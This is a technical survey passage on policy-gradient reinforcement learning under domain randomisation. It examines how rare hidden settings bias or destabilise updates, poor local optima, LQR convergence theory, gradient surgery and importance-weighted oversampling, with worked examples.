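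Liu and Feng (2022) proved a related result in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They divide the data into normal events, whose gradients average to zero, and critical events, which make up a proportion ρ of the data and supply the whole gradient. If the mean squared gradient is the same in both groups, an estimate that uses all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that sets the normal gradients to zero. The factor 1/ρ is 50 when ρ = 0.02, and a million when one driving situation in a million is critical.

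The size of this gain depends on the assumption about squared gradients. In the two-setting example, the rare gradient is 100 times larger than the common one, and setting the common gradients to zero would reduce the variance only from 200 to 196. Almost all the noise comes from whether the rare setting turns up, so running more rare episodes would help far more than discarding routine ones. Liu and Feng also warn against training on crashes alone, because the learner has to compare crashes with near misses that ended well.

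### Updates of a fixed length

High variance alone does not move the learner in the wrong direction on average. Suppose it takes plain gradient steps with a small step size and batches of 12 episodes. In 78.5 per cent of updates, the batch contains no rare episodes and the gradient estimate is −1. In the others, the estimate is at least +7.4, because even one rare episode outweighs eleven common ones. The average estimate is +1.02, and over 100 updates the estimates add up to about +102, with a standard deviation of about 41.

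The result changes if the learner rescales every update to the same length. A batch with no rare episode now moves the parameter by −1 and any other batch moves it by +1, so the average movement is

0.215 − 0.785 = −0.57.

Over 100 updates, the parameter moves by about −57 and J falls. Further training lowers J more. Increasing the batch to 35 episodes reverses the drift, because the batch is then more likely than not to contain the rare setting.

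Trust regions work roughly like this. Given a gradient estimate g, TRPO looks for the step d that maximises g·d while keeping ½ dᵀFd below a limit δ. The matrix F measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its parameters. The solution is

d = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g.

Multiplying g by 100 leaves d unchanged. With a single parameter, as in the example, d is the sign of g times a length that does not depend on g. TRPO then tests the step on the batch and shortens it if necessary, but this test does not measure the effect on settings missing from the batch. With thousands of parameters, a rare episode may change the step's direction without reversing it, so the drift of −0.57 is not a prediction for any real network. PPO has no fixed step length, but its clipping similarly limits how much one episode can change the policy, however large its return.

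In the two-setting example, the gradients never change, so the parameter drifts forever. In the leaning drone example, the best fixed lean is 1, but a learner using fixed-length updates can settle near 0, as if there were no crosswind, even though crosswind episodes occur throughout training. A batch of six or fewer episodes is more likely than not to contain no crosswind, so if we ignore the randomness in the policy's own actions, the updates push any positive lean back towards 0 more often than they increase it.

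### Evidence on rescaled and clipped gradients

Research on optimisers has produced several similar examples. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studies updates that keep only the sign of each gradient component. It gives the example of a gradient that equals 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is +4.1, but nine updates in ten go the wrong way.

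*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) compares sign updates with plain gradient updates on a problem where the learner should lower x. The gradient is 4 with probability ¼ and −1 with probability ¾. For a step size γ, a plain step improves the objective by γ/16 on average, but a sign step worsens it by γ/8. The paper's remedy stores the part of each gradient that the update left out and adds it to the next one, so that a large, rare gradient eventually has its full effect. The paper proves that this restores convergence and tests it on image classification.

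Adam, a widely used deep learning optimiser, can fail in a similar way. It divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) presents a problem in which every third gradient is large and correct, and the two between are small and point the wrong way. With a short running average, the division shrinks the large gradient to nearly the size of the others, and Adam converges to the worst point in the allowed range. Plain gradient descent does not fail this way. The paper's modified version of Adam, AMSGrad, uses the largest running average so far in this division, which stops the small gradients that follow a large one from regaining their influence.

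How much this affects a rare setting depends on how many updates Adam's running average of squared gradients covers, which is roughly the last 1,000 under a common default. In the two-setting example, about one batch in five contains a rare episode, so the average would stay almost constant and Adam's steps would be much like plain gradient steps. The danger is greater for a setting that appears in only one update in several thousand.

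Clipping shortens only gradients that exceed a threshold, and its effect is milder. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that clipping introduces an unavoidable bias when gradients are noisy, because the average of the clipped gradients differs from the clipped average in both length and direction. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) gives a quadratic problem in which a fixed threshold moves the resting point when the noise is asymmetric. In the drone example, which is also quadratic, a learner that clips each episode's gradient at 2 comes to rest where 0.9 × 2φ = 0.1 × 2, at a lean of about 0.11. A threshold of 18 or more would leave the resting point at 1, since no gradient there exceeds 18.

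There are still good reasons to limit updates. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019) points out that a single gradient can be very large and wrong, and proves that clipping can achieve the best possible convergence rates when extreme gradients are common. *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* (2024) cites evidence that they are common in policy optimisation too. One huge step can ruin a neural network policy that took hours to train. But the size of a gradient does not show whether it comes from bad luck in sampling or from a rare setting that matters.

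Whether sign updates converge depends on the shape of the gradient noise. Bernstein and colleagues proved that they converge if the noise has a single peak and is symmetric about the true gradient. They measured gradients while training an image classifier with batches of 128 and found that the noise was close to this shape, which may explain why sign updates usually work well. But a hidden setting that appears in one batch in five produces noise with two separate peaks. Larger batches bring the peaks together. *Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent and Heavy-tailed Noise* (2024) has a compatible result for a wider family of updates. If the noise is partly asymmetric, it guarantees only that the learner gets near a stationary point. How near depends on the size of the asymmetric part, which shrinks as the batch grows.

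### Three tasks with a rare event

The theory above does not specifically address hidden environment variables. The most direct evidence on them comes from the three tasks in the fingerprint paper. Paul and colleagues trained every policy-gradient method using TRPO with a divergence limit of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, and repeated each run from ten random starts.

In Cliff Walker, an agent starts near 0 on a line and moves about 0.025 left or right at each step, with a little noise. Its reward at each step is its position, so it should walk right. A cliff lies at 1 + θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and follows a Beta(2, 1) distribution. If the agent reaches the cliff, it receives a reward of −5,000 and the episode ends.

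Under this distribution, the probability that the cliff is closer than 1 + x is x². An agent that stops at 1.1 instead of 1 therefore earns 0.1 more per step in 99 episodes out of 100 and falls off the cliff in the remaining one. With the paper's discount factor, the extra reward is worth at most 10 and the expected penalty is 50, so going further is worse on average even though it looks better in almost every episode.

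**HalfCheetah** is the running-robot task introduced earlier, in which the target speed is 2 in 98 per cent of episodes and 4, with a large bonus, in the other 2 per cent. The robot has two legs and runs in a vertical plane, and its reward falls linearly with the gap between its speed and the target. The policy does not receive the target, so it has to find a compromise between the two speeds.

In the Ant task, a four-legged robot moves in three dimensions and observes a 111-dimensional state, compared with 17 dimensions for HalfCheetah. Speeds above 2 carry a 5 per cent chance of damage, which brings a large negative reward and ends the episode.

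The table gives the median expected return of the final policies, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets. "Enum" is the variant that runs every setting in each batch.

| Task | Naïve method | Enum |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walker | −135.5 (−1,478.7 to 243) | None reported (θ is continuous) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,071.1 (1,059.9 to 1,086.0) | 2,796.0 (2,442.8 to 3,428.4) |
| Ant | −1,669.4 (−1,746.9 to −1,585.2) | 273.4 (255.7 to 285.6) |

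For comparison, the main version of the method that Paul and colleagues propose had medians of 441.5, 5,464.0 and 674.2.

The robots' speeds were recorded in 100 episodes per method to see what the policies had learned. On HalfCheetah, the naïve policies ran at speeds tightly concentrated around 2, with no apparent adjustment for the higher target, while the Enum policies ran at speeds spread between 2 and 4. On Ant, the naïve policies exceeded the safe speed about half the time.

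The HalfCheetah result fits the calculation for updates of a fixed length quite well. The paper gives a batch size of 12,500 without a unit. If this counts time steps, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps as in the standard version of the task, a batch holds about 12 episodes and has a 78.5 per cent chance of including none with the higher target. At least half of the runs finished within about 26 points of one another, which suggests that they were not simply unlucky, as one would expect such close results if the updates were steadily pushing the policy towards the same place. The Cliff Walker runs varied much more.

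This explanation fits Ant less well. Each episode has a 5 per cent chance of using the damage setting, so a batch of 12 episodes misses it only 54 per cent of the time. The drift in the wrong direction would therefore be weak even if every damaged robot reversed the update. Ant episodes can also end early, and a batch would then hold more than 12 episodes and miss the setting less often.

In Ant, the naïve method's expected return fell sharply after about 750 iterations, when the robot had learned to exceed a speed of 2, and it did not recover. Until then, the risk of damage had not affected the return. A local optimum cannot explain the decline, because the learner moved away from a policy with a higher J. The updates must have gone against the true gradient, at least for a time. This also happens in the two-setting example, although an unstable optimiser could also cause a fall. Paul and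 colleagues attribute the fall to damage being so rare that the learner had too little evidence that higher speeds were worse on average.

### Which causes the experiments rule out

In these experiments, the baseline received θ as an input for every method, including the naïve one. Differences in mean return between settings, which accounted for most of the noise in the earlier drone calculation, are therefore unlikely to be the cause. However, a learned baseline can be inaccurate for settings that rarely appear in training. If most batches contain no episode with a target of 4, the baseline has little data for predicting the return of the next one.

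Enum avoids this problem because every batch includes every setting. In the two-setting example, each Enum batch would give a gradient of exactly +1.02, so even a rescaled update would move in the right direction.

Enum did much better than the naïve method on both robot tasks, so missing settings seem to matter. It closed about five-sixths of the gap between the naïve method and the best method on Ant, but only about two-fifths on HalfCheetah, where its median was still almost 2,700 points below the best method's. Random variation in the mix of settings therefore cannot fully explain the naïve method's shortfall on HalfCheetah. Noise within each setting may explain some of the rest, and so may local optima, which can trap a learner even if its gradient is exact.

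Enum needs episodes from the 2 per cent setting in every batch, so its policy trains on that setting far more often than the naïve policy does. Some of its advantage could come from this extra experience rather than from the steadier mix.

### The same cliff without the penalty

Paul and colleagues also ran Cliff Walker with a reward of 0 for falling instead of −5,000. The cliff's location still changed from episode to episode and was still hidden from the policy. The naïve method was now far more stable and learned a good policy, although their method still did better.

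This is the paper's closest approximation to a controlled test of the rare event. In this task, the severe failure appeared when a hidden variable changed the dynamics and a small part of the distribution also had an extreme return, but not when the variable only changed the dynamics.

Removing the penalty also changes the best policy, which complicates the comparison. A rough calculation from the task's rules gives a best stopping point of about 1.01 with the penalty and about 1.33 without it, since a fall then loses the agent only the rewards it would have collected later. An agent that stops at 1.33 falls in one episode in nine. The control run therefore makes each fall less harmful to the agent's total reward, but it also makes falls a normal part of good behaviour, so the learner has many more of them to learn from.

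### Related experiments and missing tests

The results from three tasks and ten starts show that a standard learner can fail badly in this way, and in more than one unlucky run, but not how common the failure is. Paul and colleagues used one optimiser, with one batch size per task, and kept the probability of each rare event fixed. They did not compare TRPO with plain gradient steps, so the role of fixed-length updates remains an inference. Training the naïve method on HalfCheetah with 12, 50 and 200 episodes per batch, once with TRPO and once with unscaled steps, would test it directly. No independent group appears to have rerun the three tasks.

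*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) varies how rare the event is, in a different kind of problem. The agent meets potential partners one at a time and can cooperate with only one per episode. Each partner is willing to cooperate with probability p, and meeting an unwilling partner always gives no reward. The agent does best if it invests heavily and waits for a partner who does the same.

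They compared PPO with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many complete sets of parameters and favours those with the highest returns. Both performed similarly when every partner was willing. As willing partners became rarer, PPO's performance fell significantly but CMA-ES's did not. Network size did not explain this, since PPO had the same difficulty with 33 parameters as with about 134,000.

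The experiment's design partly explains why CMA-ES was unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues lengthened the episodes to 100/p steps so the agent would meet about 100 willing partners however rare they were. Encounters with unwilling partners add nothing to the return, so a given policy's return hardly depends on p. A method that uses only whole-episode returns should then need about the same number of episodes at any p, although each episode takes more steps as p falls. PPO's batch size stayed at 4,000. If that counts steps, a batch contains about 4,000 meetings with willing partners at p = 1 and only about 40 at p = 0.01.

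The experiment supports the general claim that policy gradients perform worse when useful data are scarce, but it does not replicate the robot results. The agent observes what each partner offers to invest, and the willing partners come and go within an episode, so no hidden setting stays fixed throughout.

Other researchers have built benchmarks in which a few situations are very common and many are rare. *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers three such environments and reports a separate score for the rarest 20 per cent of training situations. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025) reuses two of these environments and adds a three-dimensional one. The separate score measures a shortfall of kind (b), poor performance in particular settings, so it can show that a policy does badly in rare situations even when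 they have little effect on J. Paul and colleagues instead chose events that change J a great deal.

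## When the averaged objective itself has poor stopping points

A better baseline and a steadier mix of settings bring the gradient estimate closer to the true gradient of J. But a learner with the exact gradient can still end at a poor policy, because gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current parameters. It stops wherever the settings' gradients cancel, even if a better policy exists elsewhere in parameter space.

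In the leaning-drone example, cancellation does no harm. Each setting's return is a parabola, and a weighted sum of these parabolas is another parabola with a single peak, so the gradients cancel only at the best fixed lean. When returns level off far from the best action, the gradients can also cancel at a worse one.

### Two peaks with a valley between them

As an invented example, suppose that the policy chooses one number, x. In a setting with probability 0.8 the return is exp(−x²/2), which is highest at x = 0. In a setting with probability 0.2 it is 10·exp(−(x − 5)²/2), which is highest at x = 5. The averaged objective is

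J(x) = 0.8 exp(−x²/2) + 2 exp(−(x − 5)²/2).

Each setting has a single peak, which exact gradient ascent in that setting alone would eventually reach. The average, J, has two peaks, a local maximum of 0.8 near x = 0 and the global maximum of 2.0 near x = 5. Between them, J falls to about 0.11 at x ≈ 2.28, where the two settings' weighted slopes, −0.135 and +0.135, cancel. Exact ascent on J from any start below that point ends at the lower peak, where J is 40 per cent of its global maximum.

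The boundary is where the two slopes cancel, but the main problem is the flat tail of the second peak. At x = 1, the common setting contributes a slope of −0.485 and the rare one only +0.003. The averaged gradient therefore points towards 0, and more data would only make the learner's estimate of it more accurate.

Random restarts help in this small problem. If x starts at a random point between 0 and 5, about 46 per cent of runs end at the lower peak, but five independent runs all end there only 2 per cent of the time. In a neural network, different random weights may produce much the same initial behaviour, in which case restarts explore little. That may be why ten random starts did not help the naïve learners on HalfCheetah. One way to check for a local optimum there would be to measure J for policies that run at speeds between 2 and 4.

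### What wider exploration changes

A policy that samples its action from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ tries actions on both sides of m. Its expected return averages J over those actions, which blurs the two peaks:

J_σ(m) = (1/s) [ 0.8 exp(−m²/(2s²)) + 2 exp(−(m − 5)²/(2s²)) ], with s² = 1 + σ².

As σ grows, both peaks become wider and lower, and the rare setting creates a noticeable slope further away.

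| Standard deviation of the action | Starting mean below which exact ascent ends at the lower peak | Best J while the policy still explores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.21 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.42 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 2 | No lower peak | 0.93 |

Moderate exploration barely moves the boundary. The lower peak disappears only when the standard deviation reaches about 1.52, nearly a third of the distance between the peaks. Exploring that widely reduces the policy's return by almost half. A designer can recover that return by starting with wide exploration and narrowing it once the mean has crossed the valley.

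Many policy-gradient learners adjust the standard deviation σ themselves, and they may reduce it too early. At a mean of 0 and σ = 1, the slope towards a smaller σ is about 40 times as steep as the slope towards a larger mean. The learner therefore narrows its policy around the wrong action long before it finds the better one.

Wide exploration also brings back the problem of rare events. When the policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, only about one episode in 220 combines the rare setting with an action above 4. The exact gradient of the blurred objective points in the right direction, but the learner needs large batches to estimate it.

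### Local optima in an exactly solvable problem

*A Study of Policy Gradient on a Class of Exactly Solvable Models* (McCracken, Daniels and colleagues, 2020) presents partially observable problems in which the outcome of learning can be calculated instead of simulated. The simplest is a version of the gambler's ruin, a classic random walk. An agent moves left or right along a line of positions from 0 to 9, and the episode ends at 0 or 9. Reaching 9 gives a reward of 9, reaching 0 gives none, and each step subtracts 1 from the total. The agent observes nothing, so its policy is a single number, the probability p of stepping right.

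Always stepping right is the best policy from every starting position. For a learner that begins with p = ½, standard random-walk formulas give an expected return of s² − 8s from position s, with a slope with respect to p of (4/3)·s(9 − s)(s − 3).

| Starting position | Return if always left | Return at p = ½ | Return if always right | Slope at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −7 | 1 | −21.3 |
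| 2 | −2 | −12 | 2 | −18.7 |
| 3 | −3 | −15 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −16 | 4 | +26.7 |

An agent that steps at random wanders and incurs a penalty for every step. From position 1 or 2, stepping left more often reduces the total penalty fastest, so exact gradient ascent lowers p and ends at "always left". From position 3 the slope is zero, so a sampled gradient moves the policy in a random direction. These figures are consistent with the finding of McCracken and colleagues that a purely random initial policy cannot guarantee the global optimum from positions 1, 2 or 3.

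They then studied a learner with sampled gradients. The next parameter value depends only on the current one and the latest episodes, so the parameter follows a Markov chain. They found its transition probabilities by counting every path that ends at a given position after a given number of steps, which gives the exact distribution of returns and therefore of gradient estimates. They used the chain to compute the probability that the learner reaches the optimal policy after unlimited training. This probability varies with the learning rate and the starting position. Changing the initial p from 0.5 to 0.56, or adding momentum to the optimiser, also changes the distribution of learned policies.

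So two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem can end at different optima, and the learning rate affects how likely each one is. These probabilities don't carry over to domain randomisation, because the hidden quantity here is the agent's position, which changes at every step, while θ stays fixed for the episode. The risk of reaching a suboptimal policy does carry over. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warn more generally that the objective under partial observability is usually non-convex and that gradient ascent may miss the best policy.

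### Gradient dominance and the linear-quadratic regulator

Some objectives have no poor stopping points even though they are not convex. One property that guarantees this is *gradient dominance*. For a cost C that the learner wants to minimise, it requires a constant c such that

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ c ‖∇C(K)‖²,

where K holds the policy's parameters and K* is the best choice. If the gradient is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so K must be optimal.

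The best-known example in control is the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR). Its state x evolves as

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,

where u is the control input and w is random noise. The controller applies u_t = K x_t, and its cost is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on the state and the input. The matrices A and B describe the physical system, so they play the part of θ, and K plays the part of φ. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, start from a 2018 result by Fazel and colleagues, who proved gradient dominance for a single known system. They asked whether it survives when one K must serve many systems and the objective is the average cost.

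The original proof breaks down with two or more systems. Let Σ_i(K) be the covariance of the state in system i under controller K, which measures how widely the state varies. For M systems, extending the proof gives

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ ‖ (1/M) Σ_i ∇C_i(K) Σ_i(K)⁻¹ Σ_i(K*) ‖²,

where C is now the average cost and C_i the cost in system i. Each gradient appears with its own weight, Σ_i(K)⁻¹Σ_i(K*). With one system the weight doesn't matter, since a zero gradient stays zero. With several systems, gradients that cancel in the plain average may fail to cancel after the reweighting. The bound then allows a positive gap at a point where the averaged gradient is zero.

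Fujinami and colleagues rule this out by assuming the systems are very similar. Their gradients are then nearly equal, so if the average gradient is small, each gradient is small. Under this assumption, gradient descent on a fixed sample of systems reaches the global minimum of their average cost, provided the first controller stabilises all of them and its cost is at most eight times the optimum.

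Finding such a controller is itself difficult, because a controller that leaves even one system unstable has an infinite average cost and no usable gradient. The paper solves this with *discount annealing*, which multiplies A and B by √γ. It starts with γ small enough that doing nothing is a stable policy, then raises γ to 1 in stages, improving K at each stage. Like narrowing the exploration in the two-peak example, this begins with an easier objective and gradually restores the real one.

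### How similar must the systems be?

Domain randomisation normally draws new settings throughout training instead of fixing a sample. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) proved in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that this version also works for the LQR under certain conditions. With suitable step and batch sizes, the learner comes within any chosen ε of the optimal average cost with high probability. It computes each sampled system's gradient exactly from the system's matrices, so only the choice of systems adds noise.

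The first condition limits the diameter of Θ, the set of possible systems:

diam(Θ) ≤ inf_θ 1 / (50,000 · max(‖θ̄‖, 1) · C*(θ)⁶).

Here C*(θ) is the lowest possible cost in system θ, and ‖θ̄‖ is the largest norm of the combined matrix [A B] in the set. (The paper's appendix uses the norm of B alone.) For a cost of 2 and a norm of 1, the diameter must be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷. An engineer could not measure a robot's mass that precisely and would not want to randomise it over so narrow a range.

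The second condition requires the starting controller to have a cost at most eight times the optimum and a very small gradient. If the average cost is 2 and B has norm 1, the gradient's norm can be at most 1/2,048. Gradient dominance with the paper's constant of 4 then implies that the starting cost is already within about a millionth of the optimum. The appendix adapts discount annealing to find such a start. Nguyen-Le and Matni call their similarity conditions "very restrictive" and plan to relax them.

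Both conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and for systems with a single state variable it is easy to show how much slack they contain. Write c = a + bk for the factor by which the controlled state changes at each step, with −1 < c < 1 for stability. With noise variance 1, the cost is

C(k) = −R/b² + n(1)/(2(1 − c)) + n(−1)/(2(1 + c)), where n(c) = Q + (R/b²)(c − a)²

and Q and R are the penalties on the state and the input. Both n(1) and n(−1) are positive, so C is convex in k, and an average of convex functions is convex. However much the systems differ, the average then has no poor local minimum, as long as some k stabilises them all.

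For two systems with a = 0.9 and a = −0.9, and with b, Q and R all equal to 1, a shared k must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 to stabilise both, and the best value is 0. The systems are 1.8 apart, roughly a million times the distance the theorem allows, yet gradient descent with a suitable step size still converges to 0. The argument doesn't extend to systems with more state variables, where both the cost and the set of stabilising controllers are generally non-convex.

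Fujinami and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum whose mass and length each varied between 0.75 and 1.25. Their theorem covers two-state systems that differ by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸, but in this test one entry of A alone varied by about 0.05. The method still converged to the minimum of the average cost over the sampled systems. A variant that drew one new system for each step reached about the same cost as a fixed sample of 500, although no theorem covered the variant. They also looked for cases where large differences between systems prevented convergence, and found them only where no single controller could stabilise all the systems.

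### Fresh systems, fixed systems and other algorithms

Nguyen-Le and Matni compared fresh and fixed sampling on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving back and forth. The pole's length varied uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. One learner drew eight new systems at every step, and the other drew eight at the start and kept them. Over 1,000 trials of 10,000 steps each, fresh sampling found controllers with lower cost and less variation between trials. Fresh sampling took an average of 40.5 seconds per run, and fixed sampling took 33.1.

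This is good evidence for drawing new settings, but weak evidence about poor local optima. The fixed-sample learner minimises the average over its own eight systems, and that minimum differs from the minimum over the full distribution, so the learner can solve its own problem perfectly and still do worse on the full distribution. According to Fujinami and colleagues, the bound on this error shrinks with the square root of the number of systems, so the error matters most for small samples. The step and batch sizes in the cart-pole experiment also came from tuning, not from the theorem.

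Changing the optimiser does not settle whether the learner reaches the global optimum either. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, replaced the gradient step with policy iteration, which evaluates the current controller on every sampled system and then solves one joint equation for a better controller. Each update moves only part of the way to that solution, to keep every system stable. They proved that the average cost falls at each step and that any controller the iterates converge to is a stationary point. To show that this point is the global optimum, they had to assume gradient dominance.

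In Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie's pendulum experiment, policy iteration approached the true optimum of the average over 50 systems from two very different starting controllers, which is somewhat reassuring. They could find that optimum by searching a fine grid because the controller had only two parameters. A grid search is impossible for a neural network, which is why poor local optima are hard to diagnose in practice.

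Memory in the policy can enlarge the set of systems that one controller can handle. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t with a equal to 1.1 or −1.1. No memoryless linear controller u_t = k x_t stabilises both systems, because k would have to be below −0.1 when a = 1.1 and above 0.1 when a = −1.1. The rule u_t = −0.21 x_{t−1}, which uses the previous state, stabilises both.

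However, the convergence theorem in that paper still requires similar systems, and its bound becomes stricter as the memory grows, even though longer memory allows control of a wider range of systems. A richer policy class can also be harder to optimise. In a test with a equal to 2 or −2, a controller that used the last five states reached a cost of 5.1. A more general type of controller with a smaller memory only got down to 21.8, and its optimisation was unstable.

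The LQR may be easier for policy gradients than most tasks that use domain randomisation. Its cost rises without limit as a controller approaches instability, so the gradient pushes a controller near failure strongly away from it. In the two-peak example, by contrast, returns fall almost to zero away from each peak. Many robot tasks are more like this second example. If a robot falls at the first step whichever way it moves, small changes to its policy barely change the return, and the gradient contains almost no information about how to stand.

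### Settings that pull the policy in different directions

A closely related problem arises in multi-task learning, where one policy must perform several tasks. Two tasks' gradients are called *conflicting gradients* when their inner product is negative, g₁·g₂ < 0, so that a small step along either one makes the other task worse. The leaning drone's calm and crosswind gradients conflict at every lean between 0 and 10.

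*A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a network of agents that each work on one task while jointly learning a single policy. For tabular policies, it proves convergence to a stationary point of the overall objective, which is not concave. It argues that the method reaches the global optimum only under more restrictive conditions on how the tasks' environments overlap. Overlap is especially hard to handle when θ is hidden, because the policy is not told which setting it is in.

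*Gradient surgery*, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the update when gradients conflict. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other one:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

and likewise for g₂. The learner then follows d = g₁′ + g₂′ instead of g₁ + g₂. For example, if g₁ = (−1, 1) and g₂ = (3, 1), the plain sum is (2, 2) and the surgical update is (1.6, 3.2). The update shifts towards the second parameter, on which the two settings agree.

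Whether this helps with poor stopping points follows from a short calculation. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two settings, each multiplied by its probability, so that their sum is the gradient of J. If κ is the cosine of the angle between them, then

d · (g₁ + g₂) = (1 − κ²)(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²).

A small surgical step raises J unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the right-hand side is otherwise positive. At any stationary point of J where the two gradients are not both zero, g₁ = −g₂, so they are exactly opposed and d is zero. Gradient surgery with two settings therefore cannot leave a poor local optimum of J.

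Gradient surgery can even create new stopping points. When the policy has one parameter, conflicting gradients are always exactly opposed, and surgery removes both. A drone that starts at a lean of 8 degrees would stay there with a J of 42, whereas plain ascent would reach the best fixed lean and a J of 91. This extreme case matters less for policies with many parameters, because their gradients are rarely exactly opposed by chance. With three or more settings, surgery can move the learner off a poor stationary point, but it can also move it off the global optimum.

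Sampling noise is also a problem, because the method needs a separate gradient for each setting, and if θ is continuous, a batch may contain only one episode from each. Two gradients estimated from single episodes can conflict because of noise even when the true gradients agree, and surgery would then discard useful parts of both. It probably works best with few settings and many episodes from each, where one large gradient would otherwise overwhelm smaller ones.

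Another approach, divide-and-conquer reinforcement learning by Dibya Ghosh and colleagues, postpones the conflict by dividing the possible starting conditions into groups and training a separate policy on each. Each policy then has a simpler objective, which may have fewer poor optima. The method keeps the policies from becoming too different and gradually merges them into one.

When θ is hidden, merging the specialists is the difficult step. In the two-peak example, the specialists choose 0 and 5, and fitting a single action to both by least squares, weighted by the settings' probabilities, gives 1. Its J is only 0.49, lower than either specialist's, and further ascent leads back to the peak at 0. A simpler method that works better here is to score each specialist on the full average, which gives 0.8 and 2.0, and continue training from the second.

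## Choosing the training settings to improve the next policy

In a simulator, the designer decides how often the crosswind blows. If it blows in half of the training episodes, the learner gets plenty of data on it, but the average return then includes a much larger share of windy episodes than it would under p(θ). Off-environment learning means training on settings drawn from such a distribution, q(θ), while still aiming for a high J under p(θ). The main design choices are how to pick q and whether to correct the gradient for the difference between q and p.

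### Weighting the episodes

*Importance sampling* corrects for the difference by multiplying each episode's gradient estimate by p(θ)/q(θ). The q in the weight cancels the q in the sampling:

Σ_θ q(θ) · (p(θ)/q(θ)) · ∇R(θ, φ) = Σ_θ p(θ) ∇R(θ, φ) = ∇J(φ).

The estimate is unbiased for any q that gives some probability to every setting that can occur under p.

In the earlier example, the gradient is −1 in the common setting and +100 in a setting with probability 0.02. If the simulator runs the rare setting half the time, a rare episode gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and a common one gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted gradients are +4 and −1.96. Their average is still +1.02, but the variance falls from about 200 to 8.9, so the learner needs about nine episodes instead of 190 to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean gradient.

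Oversampling also fixes the problem with fixed-length updates. A batch of 12 episodes now moves the policy in the right direction whenever at least four of them are rare, which happens 93 per cent of the time. The average movement is +0.85 per update, compared with −0.57 when sampling from p(θ).

The variance of the gradient estimate is lowest when q(θ) is proportional to p(θ) times the root-mean-square size of the gradient in that setting. In this example, the best q gives the rare setting a probability of 67 per cent and has a variance of 7.8, so a rough guess of one half increases the variance only a little. A very bad guess can do harm, as in the leaning drone example. The table gives the variance of one episode's gradient estimate at a lean of 0.

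| Crosswind episodes in training | Weight in calm air | Weight in crosswind | Variance, single baseline | Variance, setting-aware baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no oversampling) | 1 | 1 | 1,026 | 126 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 303 | 36 |
| 99% | 90 | 0.1 | 5,764 | 818 |

Sampling half the episodes from the crosswind and adding a setting-aware baseline each reduce the variance of the estimate, and together they cut it by a factor of 28. When 99 per cent of episodes come from the crosswind, calm episodes are so scarce and have such large weights that the estimate is worse than with no oversampling.

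### When the weight requires a model of the dynamics

The weights are easy to compute if the simulator draws θ once per episode. Each episode's weight is then p(θ)/q(θ), where p is the true distribution of θ and q is the one used in training. The probabilities of the starting state, the actions and the transitions given θ are the same in both cases, so they cancel. The designer needs the two densities and a record of each θ, but doesn't need to know how θ affects the dynamics.

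This cancellation fails in two cases. If q alters the transition probabilities themselves, the weight is a product of per-step ratios, and computing it requires a full transition model. The same model is needed if nobody recorded θ, because the weight must then compare how likely the trajectory is under all the settings together.

Products of ratios can also be very unstable. Suppose a gust has a 2 per cent chance of striking at each step and the simulator raises this to 10 per cent. Each step with a gust multiplies the weight by 0.2, and each step without one multiplies it by about 1.09. After 100 steps, an episode with the expected ten gusts has a weight of about 0.0002. An episode with no gusts is very unusual but has a weight of about 5,000, so a few such episodes would dominate the estimate.

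### Learning what to sample

A designer may not know how often to run a rare setting. Frank and colleagues adapted the rate automatically for their problem, in which a rare event can happen at any step. Their simulator lets them change only the event's probability, from its true value ε to a training value ε̂. The unknown dynamics therefore cancel here too, leaving a weight of ε/ε̂ for a transition into a rare-event state and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) for any other.

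They show that the best rate in a given state is

ε* = T/(T + U),

where T is the part of the state's value that comes from the rare event and U is the rest. Their algorithm starts at ε̂ = ½, keeps running estimates of T and U, and resets ε̂ after each step. It also keeps ε̂ a little away from 0 and 1 so that both kinds of transition keep occurring. They proved that the value estimates converge. The method evaluates a fixed policy and doesn't improve it, and the designer has to know beforehand which events are the rare ones and how likely they are. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling*, extended this kind of adaptive sampling to continuous problems, also for policy evaluation.

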